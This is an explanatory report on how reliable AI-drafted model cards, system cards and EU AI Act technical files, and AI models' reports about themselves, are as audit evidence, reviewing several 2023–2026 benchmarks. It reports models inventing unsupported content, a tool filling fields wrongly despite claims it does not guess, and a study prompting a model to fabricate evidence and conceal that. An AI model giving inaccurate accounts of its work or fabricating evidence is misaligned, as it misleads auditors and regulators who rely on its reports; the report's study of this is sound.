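# How reliable are AI-written technical documents and AI models' reports about themselves in audits?

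## What the documents are, and what an auditor needs from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers describe their systems in documents, mostly for customers, outside researchers and regulators, who have few other ways to examine those systems. Many developers now use language models, AI systems that produce text, to draft and check these documents. Some also ask a model about its own abilities or work and treat the answer as information. The reliability of these documents and answers matters most to auditors, meaning anyone inside or outside the company who has to decide whether the evidence supports a document's statements.

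### Four documents

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. The team that releases the model usually writes it and posts it beside the download. Its main readers are software developers, who use it to decide whether the model suits their purpose.

Developers usually also publish a system card for a major model, a longer report covering capability and safety tests. Research and safety staff write it, often with many contributors. It supports the developer's decision to release the model, and outside researchers, business customers and government bodies use it to judge that decision, generally without seeing the underlying test data.

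A developer's risk report is closer to an argument. The developer's own staff also write this document. They describe the ways a model could cause serious harm, the evidence on each and the safeguards in place, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Senior managers read the report before deciding whether to deploy a model or keep it in use, and some developers invite outside reviewers to read it too.

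The European Union's AI Act requires a file called technical documentation for each high-risk system. The provider, which is the company or public body that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name, writes the file for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent assessment organisations that the Act recognises. Permission to sell the system depends on this file, and the law specifies what it must contain.

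### What the European file must contain

The Act classes systems as high-risk largely by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery among its examples. The amended text on the Commission's *Article 11* page requires the provider of such a system to draw up the file before sale or first use, keep it up to date, and write it so that it demonstrates compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". Smaller firms may supply the required elements on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept.

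The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. These include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data, the measures for human oversight, the foreseeable unintended outcomes, and accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Most of this is descriptive prose, which a language model can produce fluently from very little information. Point 2(g) also requires test logs, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. An auditor can check the prose against those records.

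Sometimes the provider has no such records. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance staff on a hypothetical hiring system that passes CVs through another company's general-purpose model. The provider of the hiring system is legally responsible for it, but the model's maker holds much of the technical information. The provider may therefore lack adequate sources for parts of its file, and an AI model drafting those parts would have no adequate records to base them on.

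### Who checks the file before sale

Conformity assessment establishes whether a system meets the legal requirements, and the Act contains two versions of it. The first, internal control, has three steps, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation to assess compliance, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. The last step does compare the documentation with practice, but the provider that wrote the documentation makes the comparison.

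The second version adds a notified body, whose powers are set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The body examines the file and, where relevant, has full access to the training, validation and testing data. It may demand further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable means of verification has failed.

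For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers check their own systems without a notified body. The list, Annex III, has eight points. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 follow this procedure, called internal control. Those points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Only point 1, biometrics, can require an outside check, and even there a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose internal control.

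High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, follow the procedure in the relevant product law. Where that law lets manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying standards, they may do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that no conformity assessment against the Act's requirements applies to vehicles. They also argue that borrowing procedures from product law leaves risks specific to AI poorly covered.

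For hiring, credit and exam-scoring tools, then, the only check before sale is the provider's own review of its file. If the provider's staff miss an error, whether a person or a model introduced it, no independent reader will see it until an authority asks for the document.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

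The regulation's preamble attributes this to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national assessment frameworks. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. If the others are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has issued no common specifications in their place, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

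The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the obligations of their providers. It does not mention the later part of the same chapter that contains Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until the other rules apply. Systems already on the market at the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

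Other parts of the Act already apply. Its first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and a ninth, on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, since 2 December 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and most remaining rules since August 2026. A provider that already has a file in the Annex IV format has prepared early, and the file's existence does not prove that anyone in authority has seen it.

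Article 11 and Annex IV do not require a provider to record whether a person or a model wrote the file. The provider is responsible in either case, because under Article 47, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up a signed declaration of conformity. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A system card that a model drafted and an employee reviewed would probably fall within that exception. Outsiders who find a mistake in a published card therefore often cannot tell whether a person or a model made it, so a count of such mistakes is not an error rate for language models.

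### Drafting, checking and self-report

Take the sentence "The model refuses requests to write malware." A language model can stand in three different relations to it.

An AI model may have drafted a sentence in a technical document from a table of test results, in which case anyone with the table can check it. The model may instead have checked someone else's sentence against the table. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge, and it typically fails by missing faults or raising false alarms. Or an evaluator may have asked the model whether it refuses certain requests and recorded its answer. That answer is a self-report, a model's statement about its own abilities, behaviour, work or internal states. There is no source document to check it against, so an auditor can test it only by finding independent evidence of what the model does.

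One recent tool shows the first two roles together. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extract facts from a system's documentation and write out the legal requirements the system would have to meet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then checked the requirements against the law. The researchers chose a checker from a different model family because a model may rate text too generously when a similar model wrote it. Neither model described itself, so good results from this tool would not be evidence about self-reports.

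Drafting and self-reporting are harder to separate when a developer has a model write its own system card. A sentence about refusals that the model writes from a table of test results is drafting, while a remark about its general behavior that it adds without a source to work from is a self-report. The two look alike in the card, so an auditor needs to know what material the model had when it wrote them.

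### Five kinds of error

The examples below all concern one invented hiring tool. In March the provider's own staff tested version 3 on 400 CVs, all from Ireland. According to the test log, the tool's output matched the judgment of experienced recruiters in 91% of cases overall, and in 78% when the applicant was over 55.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example from the tool's file |
|---|---|---|
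| False statement | The evidence contradicts it | The file gives overall agreement as 94%. |
| Omission | A material fact is in the evidence and missing from the document | The file gives the 91% and leaves out the 78%. |
| Misattribution | The content is right and the stated source is wrong | The file credits the March test to an independent laboratory. |
| Outdated statement | It was true of an earlier version or date | The provider replaces the ranking model in June, and the file still gives 91% as the current figure. |
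| Conclusion stronger than its evidence | The facts are right and the inference goes beyond them | The file concludes that the tool is accurate for applicants throughout Europe. |

Wrongly attributing a result to an independent source is more than a clerical error, even if every number is correct, because the reader will trust the result more than the test justifies. Statements can also easily become outdated even if they were true when written. The European Commission's page for Article 43 is a mild example, since it still shows the third paragraph that the July regulation replaced, but under a notice that the text is not up to date.

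The law makes coarser distinctions. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a company faces a fine if it answers a request from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The file with the missing 78% would arguably be both incomplete and misleading, though every sentence in it is correct.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a document's statements are supported by the sources it was written from. Completeness is the degree to which the document contains what it should contain. In their simplest form both are fractions:

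- faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements in the document
- completeness = required items present ÷ all required items

Suppose a file should contain 25 items. One draft makes 10 correct statements, each covering a different required item, so its faithfulness is 10/10 (100%) and its completeness is 10/25 (40%). A second draft covers all 25 items correctly but adds 15 unsupported statements, so its faithfulness is 25/40 (about 63%) and its completeness is 25/25 (100%). A reader who looks only for false statements will pass the first draft, although it lacks 15 of the 25 required items.

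In the fact-extraction step of the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, the tool read two or three documentation files for each of two open-source systems and proposed 15 facts in all. A majority of the five experts judged each fact correct, though not always unanimously; 62 of their 72 individual answers were yes. But of the 44 facts the tool needs to classify a system, 38 stayed unknown for one system and 39 for the other. The model did not necessarily miss these facts, because the tool reads only documentation, not code, and cannot extract what the developers did not write down.

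Strictly speaking, a writer can omit a fact only if it exists somewhere in the evidence. If the provider of the hiring tool had never tested it separately on older applicants, the file would be incomplete under Annex IV, but the writer would have left nothing out. The provider would have to run that test, because editing the file can't supply the missing results.

A document can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, for example if the source is a faulty test log. Completeness depends on who draws up the list of required items. Annex IV provides a list for high-risk systems, but developers largely choose what goes into a system card, so an auditor has to decide what the card should contain before measuring what is missing. Auditors check faithfulness by vouching, which means following a statement in the document back to its source, and completeness by tracing, which means following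 a fact in the source forward to the document.

### What financial auditors do with management's word

Financial auditors have a settled rule for statements by the party they are examining. They ask the company's managers for written representations, which are statements that confirm certain matters or support other evidence. The rule is in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority's version of an international standard.

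Auditors must request representations from management. If management will not confirm that it has met its responsibilities for the accounts and handed over all the relevant information, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means declining to give one on the accounts. But representations "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about anything they cover, and even a reliable one does not reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect.

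The standard gives practical reasons for asking anyway. An auditor cannot establish from the records alone that management has supplied everything relevant, so someone has to ask. There may also be too little other evidence of management's intentions, which can affect the value of an investment. A written request may make managers think harder, and a refusal can be a sign of a significant problem. If a representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict. If that fails, the auditor reconsiders management's competence, integrity and diligence, as well as the reliability of its other statements and of the audit evidence in general.

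The rule that such statements are insufficient applies almost unchanged to a model's self-report. A model's statement that it refuses malware requests gives an auditor a reason to test its refusals, but it can't replace the test. Models differ from managers, however, in whether their statements are necessary. IAASA expects managers to know enough to make representations because they run the business and are responsible for its accounts, while a model has no legal responsibility for its file. Experiments must also establish whether a model has what researchers call privileged access, meaning knowledge about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same text. An auditor with access to the model and its test logs can often do without its self-report.

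The treatment of conflicts applies only partly to AI models. When a manager's statement proves false, the auditor has grounds to doubt the others, because they all depend on the same person's honesty and care. A model may be wrong about its training data and right about its refusals, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. But auditors can put one question to a model a thousand times in fresh sessions and compare the answers with its behaviour in a thousand test cases, which would be impractical with a manager.

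A statement by the provider's responsible staff, for instance that they have given the auditor every test log, is a closer counterpart to the written representation. A model may well have drafted the statement, so the auditor can borrow another provision from the standard and ask the signatories to confirm that they made whatever inquiries they needed before signing.

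## Benchmarks of machine-written model cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Several groups have built benchmarks for writing model cards. Typically, a language model writes a card for a published AI model from the accompanying papers and code, and people or other models score it. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how good human-written cards are, since those also have large gaps.

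### What human-written cards contain

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 model repositories (folders holding a model's files) on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search for standard sections found a training section in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. The cards of the hundred most downloaded models were fuller, with limitations in 39% and evaluation in 47%.

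Even this baseline is not purely human-written. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched wording that two model-building tools insert automatically. These tools fill in a template, so the matches are not evidence about language models.

The figures are four years old, and a keyword search can show that a section exists but not that its contents are true. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers a newer sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% included evaluation metrics, roughly 60% named uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% discussed interpretability, or how far people can understand how the model works. The samples and scoring methods differ too much to establish a trend. In both studies, though, developers wrote more often about how they built a model than about where it should not be used.

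Large companies leave gaps as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 major developers on how much they disclose about their flagship models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. The mean was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The mean was 58 in 2024, but the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several stricter, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

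No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers need to know to interpret a benchmark score. According to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

The index team also compared people with an AI agent by having the team and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 separately search public documents for disclosures from the six companies that had submitted no report. On average per company, the agent missed information that people had found for 8 indicators and found information that people had missed for 13. It did worst on training data and computing resources, which Wan and colleagues think require close reading of a few long documents. It also returned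 irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found. The human team's errors were mostly omissions, so a card or report compiled by experts is not a complete reference to grade against.

### From answering questions to drafting a card

Language models did badly in an early test of answering the questions a model card should cover. Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Model Insights*, wrote 20 such questions. Students extracted the answers from the papers on 25 language models, producing 500 question-and-answer pairs. An expert then graded the answers that four AI models gave about five of those 25 models. ChatGPT-3.5 did best, with 25% of its answers fully correct, 43% partly correct and 32% incorrect. Meta's LLaMA 7B gave no fully correct answers and 83% incorrect ones. The AI models often repeated things memorised in training that were not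 in the papers. ChatGPT-3.5 frequently gave the training hardware as three V100 graphics processors, whichever model the question was about.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, made the language model work from sources. Their system, CardGen, treats a card as 31 questions in seven sections and handles each question as follows:

1. The language model splits the question into smaller ones.
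2. It reads the section headings of the model's paper and of its README, the introductory file in its code repository, and picks the sections most likely to hold the answer.
3. It writes a provisional answer from its own knowledge. A search program uses this text as a query and retrieves the most similar passages, eight from the chosen sections and four from elsewhere.
4. It receives a role, such as developer or ethicist, and writes the final answer from the retrieved passages.

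A wrong provisional answer can still help CardGen find the passage containing the right one, if the two texts are similar. CardGen then joins the 31 answers into a card.

The accompanying dataset, CardBench, has 4,829 model cards with links to source documents. It also has 865 data cards, the equivalent documents for datasets, with a link to a paper or a repository. The researchers tested CardGen on a smaller set of model cards, 294 of which had both a paper and a repository as sources. They scored it in three ways. Automatic measures compared the wording and meaning of each answer with the retrieved passages. GPT-4 estimated how many of an answer's statements those passages supported. For each of 50 models, two annotators ranked eight cards, seven written by different language models and one by a person. The table gives the average score for five of the eight writers, from 1 for last place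 to 8 for first.

| Criterion | Human | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 | 2.50 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 | 1.84 |
| Objectivity | 2.03 | 7.16 | 6.33 | 5.23 | 2.12 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 | 2.09 |
| Reference quality | 6.13 | 6.75 | 5.40 | 4.28 | 1.63 |

The human cards ranked last on completeness and narrowly first on accuracy. These ranks do not show how many statements were wrong, and even the top card for accuracy may have contained errors. The completeness result was partly due to the test's design, because CardGen addressed all 31 questions that the annotators used to judge every card. The human cards in the test set averaged about 700 words and GPT-3.5's about 4,000. Hugging Face staff had written the human cards, so the comparison does not show how a language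 model would do against the people who built the system.

GPT-4 scored its own summaries of test results at 86% for faithfulness and its own answers on bias, risks and limitations at 64%. The corresponding figures were 85% and 71% for Claude 3 Opus and 83% and 55% for GPT-3.5. An unsupported statement about a risk may still be true, but an auditor would have to find another source for it.

### Reference cards written by models

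Human-written cards this incomplete are a poor standard for judging machine-written ones. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses reference cards written by language models. The benchmark, released in April 2026, contains 2,541 cases, each combining a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. The researchers narrowed 15,727 candidates to 4,068 and used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to check that the three sources matched.

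Producing a reference card took three steps. First, the same Qwen model rated every passage for its relevance to each field of the card. Three smaller models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) then each drafted an entry from the relevant passages, with a supporting quotation. Finally, an editor model checked the three drafts against the sources and either chose the best or merged them. The researchers used two editors, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-3-14B, and combined their outputs to form the reference card.

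They validated this process in four parts, numbered D1 to D4:

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D1, retrieval | Five models matched passages to fields, scored on 276 decisions where two experts agreed | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct did best: its first choice was right 63.5% of the time, and its top five contained 46.9% of the correct matches |
| D2, drafting | Comparison of the three models' drafts for similarity | Many fields differed widely; drafts on ethics were alike mainly because the sources contained little and the models wrote similar placeholders |
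| D3, editing | Two doctoral students and three LLM judges rated edited and unedited versions of 100 cards from 1 to 5 | Both students clearly preferred the edited versions |
| D4, choice of editor | Comparison of the two editors on the same 100 cards | The students' average was 4.07 for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.08 for Mistral-3-14B |

The students' ratings are the main human evidence that the reference cards are good. The first student gave the two edited versions 4.48 and 4.36, and the unedited one 3.71. The second gave them 3.67 and 3.80, and the unedited one 2.97. The paper reports a mean human score of 4.41 for the edited cards, but that is the first student's average alone. The average for both students is about 4.07. Their scores for individual cards correlated at 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The students rated the cards but did not correct them, so any error they noticed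 would have stayed in the benchmark's answer key.

### Faithful cards that leave things out

In the main experiment, ten models wrote cards from the paper alone. Three LLM judges scored a sample of 500 from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. The researchers used a program to measure completeness on all 2,541 cases, as the share of fields filled in the reference card that were also filled in the new card. This score does not measure whether the contents are correct.

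| Model | Faithfulness, model cards | Completeness, model cards | Faithfulness, data cards | Completeness, data cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.50 | 79% | 4.33 | 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.32 | 22% | 4.14 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.10 | 19% | 3.93 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 18% | 3.88 | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.97 | 73% | 3.81 | 46% |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 3.80 | 64% | 3.45 | 56% |
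| Mistral Small 24B | 3.75 | 33% | 3.39 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.72 | 51% | 3.40 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.49 | 49% | 3.18 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.38 | 13% | 3.18 | 38% |

Zhang and colleagues' scores give little support to their claim of a fundamental trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. One model ranked first on both measures for both model cards and data cards, and on data cards the two scores mostly rose together. But a faithful card can still be very incomplete. GPT-5 Mini had the second-best faithfulness score on model cards and filled about a fifth of the fields, and even the leading model left out 21%.

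The researchers also tested whether fields were missing because the model lacked sources. They gave the leading model all three sources for 100 cards, and the students' ratings changed by about 0.02 points. They conclude that the model struggles to find facts scattered through long documents. However, the students rated the five quality criteria, not completeness, so the model may have filled more fields with the extra sources.

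A simpler experiment gives better evidence that models omit facts from the text they are given. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking move the text of 48 existing cards into a standard template, telling it to keep everything and add nothing. To check the result, they listed the separate facts in each original card, typically about 69. GPT-4o mini drafted the lists and two of the researchers corrected them.

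The median card kept 93.8% of its items. Six cards kept everything, and the worst kept 47.9%. Advice on how to use the model was among the material most often lost. In 147 of the 1,440 subsections (10.2%), Gemini invented or misread content. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations had the most errors, each with faults in 15 of the 48 cards. Gemini often listed businesses and educators as intended users when the original card had not mentioned them. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of the ethics section as if it were the content.

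The same researchers then removed the original cards and had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write all 48 cards from the remaining files and the associated papers. It had to cite a source for everything and write "Insufficient information" where it found none. Twenty-six of the cards (54%) were entirely correct, and the median card among the rest had one inaccurate subsection. The usual faults were speculation and citations to sources that did not contain the stated fact. An auditor can catch the bad citations by opening the cited source. The test was favourable because the researchers had chosen popular models whose developers had written at least 1,000 words about them.

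### When the documentation is missing

*How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit* reports NVIDIA's tests of its own model card generator with and without documentation. The tool retrieves passages from a repository's documents, settings files and code, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracts the facts for each field. On the standard set of public repositories, the tool filled 91% of the fields with 76% accuracy. When NVIDIA deleted every PDF, Markdown and text file and ran the tool again, completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28% across five models.

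The two accuracy figures do not have the same denominator. The 76% is a share of the filled fields, because NVIDIA excludes placeholders such as "not found" from the count. The 28% is a share of "verifiable fields", which the company does not define. If these are the filled fields, the two figures are comparable. If they are all the fields in the card, a blank counts against the tool. For a card with 100 fields, the results would be:

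| Case | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation present, 76% of filled fields | 69 | 22 | 9 |
| Documentation removed, 28% of filled fields | 17 | 44 | 39 |
| Documentation removed, 28% of all fields | 28 | 33 | 39 |

On both readings, the tool filled in more fields wrongly than correctly once the documentation was removed. NVIDIA says that the tool does not guess and flags gaps for human review. Blanks did rise from 9 to 39, but the 33 to 44 wrong answers are hard to reconcile with that description. An auditor can see that a blank field is missing information, but a wrong entry looks just like a right one. It is also possible that the verifiable fields are a smaller group, in which case NVIDIA has confirmed fewer than 28 correct fields and some of the others are unchecked rather than wrong.

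The 76% is also hard to interpret, because NVIDIA's breakdown by model gives accuracies of about 80% to 92%, all higher than the overall figure. The breakdown covers only the overview part of each card, so the overall figure may include the separate parts on bias, explainability, privacy and safety. An AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's page gives the fall from 76% to 28% but doesn't mention that the denominator changed, so a reader who stopped there would take the figures as directly comparable.

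### How far to trust the scores

MetaGAI's reference cards may have been biased towards the top-scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. That model selected the evidence from which other models wrote the reference cards. If it selected the same passages when tested, it would tend to fill in the same fields. In about 64% of cases, the editors also chose a draft written by a smaller Qwen model, and one of the three LLM judges was a Qwen model. Similarity between Qwen models cannot fully explain the result, since Qwen3-32B scored poorly. The two students also rated the winner's cards well above the unedited drafts (4.36 versus 3.46). Its lead on quality is therefore more credible than its lead on completeness, which depends entirely on the reference cards.

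The reference varied with the model that edited it. Working from the same sources, Mistral-3-14B marked 8% of model-card fields as not provided and GPT-OSS-20B marked 17%. At least one of them was often wrong about what the sources contained, and a card's completeness score would depend on which model was used.

The LLM judges differed in how strongly their scores correlated with the two students'. The correlations were 0.70 and 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, 0.67 and 0.49 for Llama-3.3-70B, and only 0.09 and 0.19 for GPT-OSS-120B, where the 0.09 was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues averaged all three judges' scores to reduce the bias of any one judge, but this still gave a third of the weight to GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores correlated only weakly with the students'.

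Measures of textual similarity are a poor guide to quality. Singh and colleagues describe an answer that named the wrong test dataset but still scored 0.795 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. In the MetaGAI results, Mistral Small 24B had the highest word overlap with the reference data cards and one of the lowest quality scores. Toma and colleagues report a mean similarity of about 0.9 between their generated cards and the originals, but their manual count of errors is much more useful to an auditor.

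All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and several used small, cheap versions. Current models would probably find more of the facts in a long paper and invent fewer. Better models would help less with weaknesses in the sources. Liu and colleagues warn that papers and README files may overstate what a model can do, and a faithful card would repeat the overstatement. Most of the test cases also came from well-documented models, whereas more than half of the repositories Liang and colleagues examined had no card.

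The benchmarks also rely on public documents. A developer's staff can give a model internal test logs when it drafts a system card or a regulatory file. The logs might make the draft more accurate, but they would also give the model more information that it could omit. Researchers would need both the logs and the finished document to measure those omissions, and none of these benchmarks includes the logs.

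## Tests of models that draft or check regulatory files and risk assessments

Researchers have tested how well language models draft and check regulatory files and risk assessments. The results are harder to interpret than those of the model card benchmarks, because experts often disagree about the right answer. A model card mostly reports facts that a reader can look up in its sources, but a regulatory file must also show that a system meets legal requirements, and a risk assessment must rate dangers that may never have occurred.

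### A convincing file for an imaginary system

Very little technical documentation written for the AI Act is public, so Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, had a language model invent some. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which they chose partly for its low price, produced 120 excerpts in three steps:

1. It described fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and traffic safety, and made up a provider for each.
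2. It wrote compliance profiles, which are instructions on whether a system should breach a particular article of the Act, and how. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle breach. The five articles they used cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity.
3. It wrote the section of documentation for that article, following the profile. The prompt allowed it to invent evidence and told it not to reveal that the evidence was fictional.

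In one case, the planted flaw was that a fictional system for predicting traffic hazards had been trained mostly on data from affluent districts. The model described the system with made-up figures. It wrote that the training data contained 3.2 million labelled incidents from 25 districts, that outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and that the system underestimated the risk in those areas by 17%.

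Six people with legal training (two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student) rated the excerpts, with three people rating each one. They scored plausibility from 1 to 5, based on whether a large European company might realistically give such a text to its compliance assessor. The median score was 4. Of the 360 scores, 276 (77%) were 4 or 5, and 34 were 1 or 2.

The scores show that a cheap model can write detailed, professional documentation for a system that doesn't exist. An auditor therefore can't treat precise figures in the prose as a sign that anyone ran the tests, and needs the signed test reports that Annex IV requires. One rater did become suspicious of the traffic excerpt because it gave figures for the bias but none for the effect of the correction. The researchers included no genuine files, so the scores don't measure how often a lawyer would mistake an invented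 file for a real one.

### How closely models matched the legal experts

The same raters also scored from 1 to 5 how likely each system was to comply with the article. Ten language models then scored the systems using the same excerpts and legal text, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. The table shows seven of the ten models. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes larger differences more heavily, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

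| Model | Same score | Too high | Too low | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.863 |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 0.849 |
| Grok 4 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0.775 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.772 |
| o3 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% | 0.723 |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0.624 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' on 113 of the 120 excerpts, and when it erred it was usually too strict. OpenAI's o3 mini was too lenient on more than half of them. Leniency is the worse fault in a checker because a provider is unlikely to reopen a file that has passed. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh cut its average overrating from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its average error, counting ratings that were either too high or too low, grew from 0.56 to 0.64.

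These results apply only to honest files. When the researchers asked for documentation containing breaches, they ruled out "lies or missing details", so the text generally describes the system's flaw openly and the checker only had to recognise that it broke the law. A real provider might leave out the bias towards affluent districts, and AIReg-Bench does not test whether a model would notice the omission. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get a good result from a model.

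An earlier study, *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025), used ChatGPT to find missing information in draft files for open-source systems that assess credit and estimate medical expenses, and compared the results with the opinions of three legal experts. ChatGPT did poorly on its own, especially with longer documents. The results from DoXpert, a tool that first retrieves the relevant passages, correlated moderately with the experts' opinions. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

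### Assistants that answer questions about the Act

A small company is more likely to use a ready-made compliance checker than to set up a model itself. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 such tools and examined 12. Only two of the 12, both chat assistants, use AI. Eight are questionnaires, and the other two analyse documentation or benchmark results.

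The study's main figures are therefore weak evidence about language models. Tao and colleagues ran six scenarios, from a spam filter to emotion recognition at work, through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". They did not set a correct legal answer for every case, so they give no overall error rate.

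The evidence on the chat assistants consists of individual examples. Given the same prompt, one assistant wrongly classed a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and correctly classed it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, an assistant corrected its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected, but a provider could object in the same way to a correct answer it disliked.

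Coverage was also uneven. Ten of the 12 tools dealt with prohibited practices and with high-risk classification, but only three dealt with the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Only four or five dealt with each of the requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, so a company could finish most of the questionnaires without learning what that documentation must contain.

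*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports error rates. The German company regenold invited developers to enter assistants in a challenge of 110 open questions about the Act. Each question had criteria that a correct answer must meet, and most also had a list of articles or annexes to cite. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and a program checked the references. Five purpose-built assistants took part, alongside three general systems for comparison.

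| System | Questions with every criterion met | Expected references found, to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts (comparison) | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (comparison) | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search (comparison) | 70.9% | 53.6% |
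| Anonymous university laboratory | 62.7% | 66.0% |

Even the best systems failed at least one criterion on about a tenth of the questions. A second round began with a long synthetic conversation. In this round, a simulated user objected that the first answer might contain hallucinations, and only the revised answer counted. The score of GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89.1% to 84.8%, while the unnamed model's rose from 70.9% to 76.7%, so an objection can evidently make answers better or worse.

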